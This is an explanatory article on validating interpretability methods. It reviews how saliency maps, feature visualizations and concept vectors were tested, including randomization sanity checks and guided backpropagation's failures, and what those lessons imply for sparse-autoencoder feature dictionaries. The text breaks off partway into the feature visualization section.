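# What failed vision explanation methods teach about validating feature dictionaries

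## What do saliency maps, feature visualizations, concept vectors and feature dictionaries claim to show?

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that a person wrote. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Anyone with a copy of the network can look at the weights, but nobody can read from them how it does the task. Interpretability is the study of how networks do their tasks. It produces explanations, which are pictures, labels or diagrams meant to describe what happens inside the network.

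Between about 2013 and 2020, researchers mostly explained image classifiers, largely with saliency maps, feature visualizations and concept vectors. Since 2023, many have moved to language models and feature dictionaries, which they usually learn with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). All these methods produce output that is easy to read, but that is no evidence that the output is true. Some of the vision methods were widely used for years before tests showed that their output barely depended on the model being explained.

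### Layers, activations, gradients and directions

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, which are single neurons or, in many image networks, channels. A channel applies one small filter at every position of the picture. For a given input, each unit outputs a number called its activation. A layer of 512 units turns an input into a list of 512 numbers, called an activation vector, which we can picture as an arrow in 512-dimensional space.

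A direction in this space is a mix of units in fixed proportions, for example two parts of unit 7 to one part of unit 30. Each unit has its own direction, along its axis, but the directions that mean something to a person may be different ones. The classic evidence that directions can carry meaning comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

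The gradient measures the output's sensitivity to each input value, which is the rate at which the output changes when that value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear model as an example. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation made from the gradient must change when the weights do. Real networks are not linear, and their gradient differs from one image to the next.

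### One zebra, three explanations

Suppose a classifier has labeled a photograph "zebra".

A saliency map shows how much each pixel mattered to that label. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed it by taking the gradient of the class score with respect to the image and keeping the largest absolute value across each pixel's color channels. If the bright spots fall on the animal rather than the savanna, the user concludes that the network relied on the animal.

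A feature visualization is an image optimized to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. For the unit that outputs the zebra score, the image may look like a jumble of striped flanks. Users take it to show what the unit responds to in general, rather than in a particular photograph.

A concept vector is a direction in a network's activation space that stands for a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) finds this direction by training a linear classifier to separate the activation vectors of striped things from those of random photographs. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. If moving an activation slightly in that direction raises the zebra score, the user concludes that stripes contribute to the network's "zebra" classification.

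Saliency maps start from an image, feature visualizations from a unit, and concept vectors from a concept. None of these methods gives a full list of what a layer represents. The obvious candidate for such a list was the layer's units.

### Why one unit may respond to unrelated things

Many units make poor entries in such a list because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these units polysemantic. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

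The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has units and gives each feature its own direction across many units. The definition of "feature" is still somewhat loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) settle on defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote one unit, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

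The geometry makes the idea plausible. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too, an effect called interference. Sparsity limits interference because, if each feature is active on few inputs, two overlapping features rarely occur together.

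*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well two features can be recovered from a single number when they are sparse, meaning rarely on. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the two share the number h = f₁ − f₂, so a positive h signals the first feature and a negative h the second. A readout with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, errs only when both features are on. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, this readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 percent at p = 0.01. The best linear readout recovers half, however sparse the features are.

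Elhage and colleagues also observed superposition in a tiny network they trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

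So superposition can happen, but it is less clear whether it is the reason that units in large networks are polysemantic, because polysemantic units also arise without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two perpendicular axes and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features, yet the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on-off unit and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the unit is on for feature A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it is on for either A or B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic unit.

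In autumn 2026, several researchers challenged the hypothesis itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata retrained versions of InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, no larger and on the same data, and found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's units easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90 percent of units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately, but acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for "one thing". In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-unit activations in a related model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap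 (2026) examined what units add to the output rather than what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which found across 23 open models that larger models need a smaller share of their units for each word but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest.

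These studies measure different things, and the dispute is unresolved. The dispute matters for feature dictionaries because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns a dictionary whether or not the network contains anything in superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

An SAE turns the hypothesis into an optimization problem. Let x be an activation vector. The encoder computes a list z with one number for each dictionary feature:

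z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x ≈ Wz + b

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, the entry zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant offset. The list z is normally much longer than x, but most of its entries should be zero, so that a handful of directions add up to each activation vector. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make this quantity small, on average over a large collection of activation vectors:

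‖x − (Wz + b)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared error penalizes bad reconstruction. The sum, an L1 penalty, pushes entries of z to zero, and λ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. The directions in W have length one because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average vector.

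The TopK variant keeps the k largest entries of z for each input and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty, so the user fixes the number of active features in advance. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a feature stays off.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a language model with a single 512-unit layer of this kind, and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They preferred SAEs to older, more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because SAEs can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot read, since exact sparse recovery is computationally intractable in general and an SAE is about as simple as a network layer. They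 looked for a single, easily measured number to tell whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory.

### A dictionary with two dimensions and three features

Consider a layer with two units and three features, which Shi and colleagues analyze in general form. Call the features stripes, grass and wheels, and space their directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Direction (unit 1, unit 2) |
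|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0) |
| Grass | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Wheels | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions and both offsets are zero. A picture of a striped shirt, with stripes at strength 2, gives x = (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so z = (2, 0, 0), which correctly gives stripes at strength 2 and nothing else. Neither unit could have served as the inventory here. Unit 1, for example, goes up for stripes and down for both grass and wheels.

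A picture of a zebra on the savanna has stripes and grass, both at strength 2. The vectors add up to x = (1, 1.73). The encoder computes 1, 1 and −2, so z = (1, 1, 0). These are the right two features, but each is at half its true strength. A TopK encoder with k = 1 would drop one of them. If all three features are active at equal strength, x is (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture, so no method can recover the features from x.

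The example assumes that the correct directions are already known. An SAE has to learn them, and the correct ones do not always give the lowest loss. Suppose the training pictures contain many zebras, nearly all standing on grass. A dictionary entry halfway between stripes and grass, at (0.5, 0.87), reproduces the savanna picture perfectly with one activation of 2, at a penalty of 2λ. The true pair of features needs two activations of 2, at a penalty of 4λ. If the combination is common enough, training will tend to produce a "zebra on grass" entry that corresponds to neither feature. The loss also doesn't depend on what the network's later layers do with x. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a feature's downstream effects can then serve as an independent check.

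### How features get their names

An SAE outputs directions and activations without verbal descriptions. To find out what a feature might mean, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most (its top-activating examples) and the words it makes the model more or less likely to produce next. A person uses this evidence to write a label. For large dictionaries, a language model writes the labels, and an explanation score measures how well each label predicts when the feature is active.

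One feature on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features, is active on 0.093 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words). The continuations it promotes most include "eworthy", "epad", "orious", "withstanding" and "ifications". All of them complete a word that begins with "not", so a reader will guess that the feature detects "not". This is a good guess, but a list of promoted continuations does not establish when the feature is active. Labels nearly always go beyond the measurements in this way, so validation has to cover the label as well as the direction.

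### From 2009 to 2026

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization, the principle behind feature visualization, in 2009. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to large image classifiers in 2013, in the same paper as their saliency maps. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues published a much more refined form of feature visualization, and Been Kim's group published its work on concept vectors.

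Kim then helped test the older methods. She was the last author of Adebayo and colleagues (2018), which compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from networks with random weights. She was also a joint senior author of *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which describes networks built to have feature visualizations unrelated to their behavior on ordinary images. That paper describes the field's history as a cycle in which someone introduces a method, someone else exposes its failures, and a better method starts the next round.

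Olah worked on feature visualization before he worked on dictionaries. He and Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1 that they and their colleagues presented in 2020 as an example of superposition, an interpretation Cammarata now considers mistaken. In 2022 Olah was a core contributor to *Toy Models of Superposition*, together with Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on concept vectors with Kim. Olah also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues arrived at SAEs independently at about the same time. Within two years researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

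Critical results on the usefulness, stability and completeness of feature dictionaries accumulated in 2025. That December, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) discussed the failed saliency checks alongside the problems with SAEs. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found a response to human emotions in a dead fish. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), whose title is adapted from the saliency paper's, compared SAEs with partly random versions of themselves. Some months before the Goodfire essays, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. SAEs are still in use. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable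 tool" and presented a new variant.

### Four claims that a validation can test

"The explanation works" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The least demanding claim is that the explanation depends on the model. If a method gives much the same output for a trained network and for one with random weights, that output cannot describe anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using a model and produces pictures strikingly like some saliency maps. Passing this test does not show that an explanation is accurate, since it can change with the model and still misdescribe it.

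A much stronger claim is that the explanation describes the model correctly. For a dictionary feature named "stripes", this would mean that the feature is active on all sorts of striped things and little else, and that changing its activation changes the later layers in a way that fits the name. Bricken and colleagues ask for both, and also ask that the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. Shi and colleagues divide the claim into six levels, from "some readout can detect this property in the activations" to "this account predicts what the network does in situations the account was not fitted to". Most published evidence about dictionaries has to be indirect, because nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare with.

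An explanation should also be reproducible, meaning that a second run with a different seed or data sample gives the same explanation. Kim and colleagues built a check for this into their method, because any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some concept vector. They typically recompute the vector 500 times against different random photographs and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent. A reproducible explanation is not necessarily correct, since the edge detector is also perfectly reproducible.

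Finally, an explanation can help with a task, such as finding a fault in a model or changing one behavior without disturbing others. Comparison with simpler methods matters most here, because they may do the job as well. An explanation can also be useful without being correct. Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, which is respectable given that they had trained their network on image labels alone. But a map that outlined the most prominent object in each photograph could also score well, whatever the network had relied on to choose its label.

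## Did saliency maps depend on the model they were meant to explain?

Maps made from the plain gradient are noisy, so by 2018 researchers had devised many alternatives, several of which gave much cleaner pictures. Nobody could check whether those pictures were accurate, because nobody knows which pixels a real network relied on. The randomization test avoids this problem because it requires only that the map change when the network does.

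### How the methods compute a map

Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values, and S the network's score for one class. The simplest map is the gradient, ∂S/∂x. Gradient times input multiplies it by the image, pixel by pixel:

x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

In a linear model without an offset, multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly what each pixel adds to the score. In a deep network it is only an approximation and can fail badly where the score has leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the product is too, although the input has raised the output by 1.

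*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) deals with this by choosing a baseline x̄, usually a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ evaluated at x̄ + α(x − x̄) dα

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. The pixel scores always add up to the network's score for the image minus its score for the baseline.

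Guided backpropagation changes the gradient computation itself. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, starts from the class score and works back through the network one layer at a time. Call the signal that arrives at a ReLU from above R. The two procedures pass on the following signals:

ordinary: R if the unit was on, otherwise 0

guided: R if the unit was on and R is positive, otherwise 0

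Discarding negative signals at every layer gives a much sharper picture, but the result is no longer the gradient of the score.

GradCAM works in the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let Aᵏ be the grid of activations of channel k, and let αₖ be the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all positions of the grid. The map is then

ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

A GradCAM map is as coarse as the grid of the convolutional layer it is computed from, so users enlarge it to cover the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. SmoothGrad, which works with any of these methods, averages the maps computed from many noisy copies of the same image.

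### Replacing the weights

The test first appeared in a 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks, even when the method is the gradient or integrated gradients. Their full paper later that year, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods failed the test but others passed.

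The full paper randomizes a trained network in two ways. The cascading version replaces the weights of the top layer with random numbers, then those of the top two layers, and so on until every layer is random. The independent version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. Adebayo and colleagues applied both to Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs from ImageNet, and to small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The top layer turns a network's features into class scores, so the first step of the cascade already destroys the network's ability to classify, and a map that stays the same after this step cannot be explaining the classification.

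In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until the networks got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorized its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If a map shows which parts of an image a network has learned to associate with its label, it should look different for a network trained on shuffled labels than for one trained on the correct labels.

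Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using four measures. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. One version used signed pixel scores and the other used their absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness and pattern of small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. For calibration, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

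The gradient and GradCAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed when the upper layers were randomized. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their rank correlation with the original map could fall to around zero while the object's outline stayed visible and the structural similarity (SSIM) stayed high.

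For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same architecture with completely random weights. This example may overstate the problem, because Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the original code kept guided backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers had been randomized. When they ran the test with other software, the maps still did not depend on the last layer, so the main finding stands.

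A small calculation by Adebayo and colleagues suggests why the failed methods resemble an edge detector. They took a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Each pixel feeds the nine ReLUs around it, each through a different filter weight, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights that lead to active ReLUs. In an evenly colored region, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the value changes and the edge shows up whatever the filter's weights are.

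### The same two pixels under different weights

The mixed result for gradient times input is easiest to see in a linear model applied to a four-pixel image with two black pixels. The table gives the model's weights before and after randomization.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Original weights | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
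| Random weights | −1 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.4 |

The first model gives the image a score of 4.3 and the second gives it −4.2. But many programs draw the maps by absolute value, and then both maps show two dark pixels on the left and two bright ones on the right. The rank correlation between the maps is 0.78 with absolute values and −0.78 with the signs kept. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, and the rank correlation between the two models' absolute weights, (2, 1, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 2, 3), is zero.

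Gradient times input does badly on the unsigned test here, even though every number in both maps is correct. Black pixels contribute nothing to either score, so the maps agree on those pixels, and taking absolute values removes the maps' main difference, which is in their signs.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who had devised integrated gradients with Qiqi Yan, made this objection to the workshop paper within months. In *A Note about* (2018), they traced the paper's high correlations on MNIST to two choices: taking absolute values and counting the black background, which makes up nearly 80 percent of a typical digit image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero in any network, and these shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. If half of the entries in two lists are zero in both, and the rest are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation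 is more than 0.8. With 80 percent shared zeros, it is about 0.98.

The correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps fell to zero when the maps kept their signs. When the maps used absolute values and only nonblack pixels were counted, the correlation fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Some correlation remains because, once the weights are random, the map amounts to the image multiplied by random numbers, and two such products of the same image correlate at 0.424 on average.

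Sundararajan and Taly studied only one method on one dataset and did not claim to have shown that saliency maps are trustworthy. They also conceded that people look at the picture rather than the numbers, so a careless visualization can hide a real difference. A doctor or engineer who sees only the unsigned picture still cannot tell the trained network from the random one.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much of the similarity between maps from the trained and randomized models comes from multiplying by the input. They computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor (x − x̄). Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascading randomization on, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the full version. The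 rank correlation dropped to near zero for both versions once the last layer was randomized. On the same images, the full version therefore passes the check by rank correlation but fails it by SSIM. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at maps with and without the factor to see how much of what they show comes directly from the input image.

They also noticed that randomizing the weights made the network's function less smooth, so a sum over a limited number of steps approximated the integral in integrated gradients less accurately. Some of the change in the method's maps may therefore be numerical error, which would help the method pass the randomization test.

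### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Guided backpropagation fails even when the signs of its attributions are kept. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives a mathematical explanation of the failure.

The analysis starts with a network that has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and an output layer of random weights. Each filter w looks at a small patch y of the image and is active if w · y > 0. Working back from the class score, guided backpropagation drops every filter that has a negative output weight or was not active. At each patch, this leaves an average of the active filters with only positive weights. These filters point in random directions on the same side as y, so their components perpendicular to y cancel and the average points along y. Guided backpropagation therefore reproduces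 each patch, up to a scaling factor, and so reproduces the whole image.

The result of this calculation does not depend on the class. Choosing another class changes which filters have positive output weights, but the average over many random filters is the same. The plain gradient, by contrast, keeps the negative output weights, so positive and negative contributions cancel along y as well, leaving noise.

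The argument holds only if there are enough filters for the average to settle, and smaller filters require fewer of them. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colors, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole image as input, would need an enormous number of units. When they tested such a network with 70,000 hidden units on a shrunken image, its guided backpropagation map was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

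The theory assumes random weights, so it has to be adjusted for trained classifiers. The first layer of a trained network mostly detects edges and ignores patches without them, and later layers filter out more. Guided backpropagation therefore recovers only part of the photograph, which explains why its maps have clean backgrounds. In VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, Nie and colleagues found that this filtering was nearly the same for every unit of the first fully connected layer, so the choice of class could hardly affect the map.

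Several experiments support this account. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, the researchers measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes, which was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. When they loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers and left the fully connected layers random, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as with a fully trained network.

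The first two experiments do not change the trained network's weights, and its guided backpropagation map still does not depend on the class it is supposed to explain. Objections to randomizing weights therefore do not apply to this evidence.

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger family of methods, which includes some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods pass "relevance" back from the class score instead of a gradient. In the versions that allow only positive relevance, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends toward a matrix whose output points in the same direction whatever the input. Suppose each layer's matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). After one layer, a signal of (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), and a signal of (0, 1) becomes (1, 2). After three layers, they are (14, 13) and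 (13, 14). The maps for two different classes are then nearly identical once they are rescaled for display.

In VGG-16, one method with modified backpropagation rules produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues also sent random signals back from the upper layers, and in nearly all the methods with modified rules the signals ended up with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Of the methods they had expected might fail, the exception was DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance mix. They left guided backpropagation to Nie and colleagues' analysis because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, so the matrix argument does not apply. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that both groups of methods produce clean pictures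 and are insensitive to weights for the same reason, which is that the backward signal lines up with the input.

### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

If a photograph contains one centered object, a good map for a trained network will highlight that object. A random network may also respond most strongly there, because that is where the edges are. The two maps would then agree even if the method were perfect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the method ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that using MNIST or ImageNet makes this mistake likely. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it shapes both the trained model and the images on which researchers compare the maps.

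Researchers designed tasks in which the correct saliency map would differ from a map of the most visible part of the image. In one task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. Both reached 99 percent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither map resembled the one from a random network.

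Another task placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso, so the network could ignore the other photograph. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 classifier labeled about 77 percent of the pairs correctly. Its guided backpropagation map covered only the espresso, while maps from a random network and from the network before fine-tuning covered both photographs. The plain gradient gave the same result. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

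This is good evidence that guided backpropagation is not just an edge detector, which would have outlined the baboon too. But it does not conflict with the theory, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differed in all their layers, including the convolutional filters that determine which patches appear in a guided backpropagation map. A network whose task does not require recognizing baboons can learn filters that suppress them. Their experiments do not address whether the map can show why a single network preferred one class to another, and Nie and colleagues' results suggest that it mostly cannot.

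The result of the test depends on the type of data as well as the task, so a method's result on photographs does not carry over to text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the cascade on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Even the full version of integrated gradients passed, and the typical similarity between maps before and after randomization was close to zero. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the scores over that list to get one score per token. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel in the sum, and the list has no visible outline that could survive multiplication by random numbers.

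### Noise scores well

The most general criticism concerns the methods that pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the test rewards low similarity, and nothing is less similar to a map than random noise. Their proof uses the formula for SSIM, which multiplies a term for average brightness by this one:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

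Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the fraction is close to zero. A method that returned new random noise every time, regardless of the network, would therefore get a nearly perfect score.

This matters for real methods because the gradient of a deep ReLU network itself resembles noise. The plain gradient may do well on the test partly because it is sensitive to the weights and partly because it is noisy, and the score cannot separate the two.

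Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its computation in place, so a correct map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. By their formula, the weaker group has about a 6 percent chance of contributing more than the stronger one.

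The problem is worse in networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Binder and colleagues randomized individual late layers of one such network, ResNet-34, and found that its 1,000 class scores still correlated significantly with the original scores. A saliency map that changed completely would then be wrong, because the network's behavior had not changed completely.

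This objection is strong against the independent version of the test, which randomizes one layer at a time, and against any requirement that similarity fall to zero. It is weaker against the first step of the cascade, because randomizing the final layer scrambles the class scores and no skip connection bypasses that layer.

Binder and colleagues instead tested each map by blurring the 30 regions it scored highest in a photograph, one after another, and recording how quickly the network's confidence fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the randomization test's.

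These results do not show that guided backpropagation explains how a network chooses between classes. Blurring the edges of the main object should hurt almost any classifier, so a map could do well by finding those edges without reflecting anything particular to the network. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that blurred patches are unlike the training images. A stricter version of the occlusion test retrains the network after removing the pixels, so that the drop in performance cannot be due to unfamiliar-looking images. Sixt and colleagues report that guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly on this version, and both did worse than choosing pixels at random. The blurring results do show that a method can be insensitive to the upper layers and still locate pixels that matter to the output.

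### Changing the methods and changing the test

Some researchers responded by changing the saliency methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares each pixel's gradient-times-input scores across classes. It keeps a positive score for a class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. For a network trained on random labels, the ordinary map of a handwritten 3 still showed the 3, but the new map did not. This fixes a real defect, since a pixel that supports every class equally doesn't explain why the network chose one of them. But passing the test is weak evidence for a method designed to pass it, especially since noise also passes.

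*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), by Anna Hedström and colleagues, proposed two changes to repair the test. The first keeps the layer-by-layer comparison but averages each map over many slightly noisy copies of the input, which reduces the advantage that noisy methods get. The second replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much a map's complexity rises when the whole network is made random, where complexity is the entropy of the map's pixel scores. The idea is that a trained network should give a more orderly map than a random one.

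Pure noise scores zero on the second version because it is equally disordered before and after randomization, and an edge detector also scores zero. But this version skips the intermediate steps of the cascade, so it cannot detect a method that ignores the final layers. Guided backpropagation might well pass it. Nie and colleagues found that its maps show every detail of the photograph in a random network but only selected patches in a trained one, which would probably count as a rise in complexity.

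Binder and colleagues suggest other refinements, such as leaving out pixels to which the lower layers do not respond and subtracting whatever passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that these depend on the architecture, so the test would lose its main advantage, that anyone can apply it to any network. They recommend using the current test only to check whether randomization affects a map at all, and never to rank methods that pass.

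### What a pass or a failure permits

Passing the test therefore justifies very little confidence in a map. A reviewer of the original paper for NeurIPS, the conference that published it, wrote in 2018 that the test "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones". GradCAM passed, for example, yet Sixt and colleagues cite work by Tom Viering and others who could make its maps show whatever they liked by slightly modifying a network's architecture.

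Researchers still conclude more than this from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier designed to be interpretable, ran the cascade and found low similarity between the maps from before and after randomization. It took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity shows that the method isn't just detecting edges in the image, but the maps could still be inaccurate.

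A failed randomization test can justify a firmer conclusion if the randomization changed the network's output and the comparison kept signs and ignored pixels that score zero by construction. A map that stays the same under those conditions cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another. The case against guided backpropagation is strong because the theory predicts the failure and because the map also stays the same when researchers change the class but not the weights. The case against integrated gradients was much weaker and mostly concerned how people drew and compared the maps.

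A method that fails may still be good enough for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of saliency maps for a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Local details of the tissue are enough to predict the disease, and a scan of an affected brain contains little evidence for a competing diagnosis, so it may not matter much that the map ignores the later layers. A doctor could use such a map to find suspicious tissue, but not to check how the network weighed that evidence.

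## Do images optimized to excite a unit show what it responds to in normal use?

Unlike some saliency maps, a feature visualization is almost guaranteed to depend on the model, because the procedure follows the unit's own gradient and different weights normally produce a different picture. But the picture may not accurately show how the unit behaves in normal use. The procedure searches for the input that excites the unit most, while users want to know how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, which usually excite it far less.

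### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, treated the search for such an input as an optimization problem. Let h(x) be the unit's activation on image x, with the network's weights held fixed. They looked for

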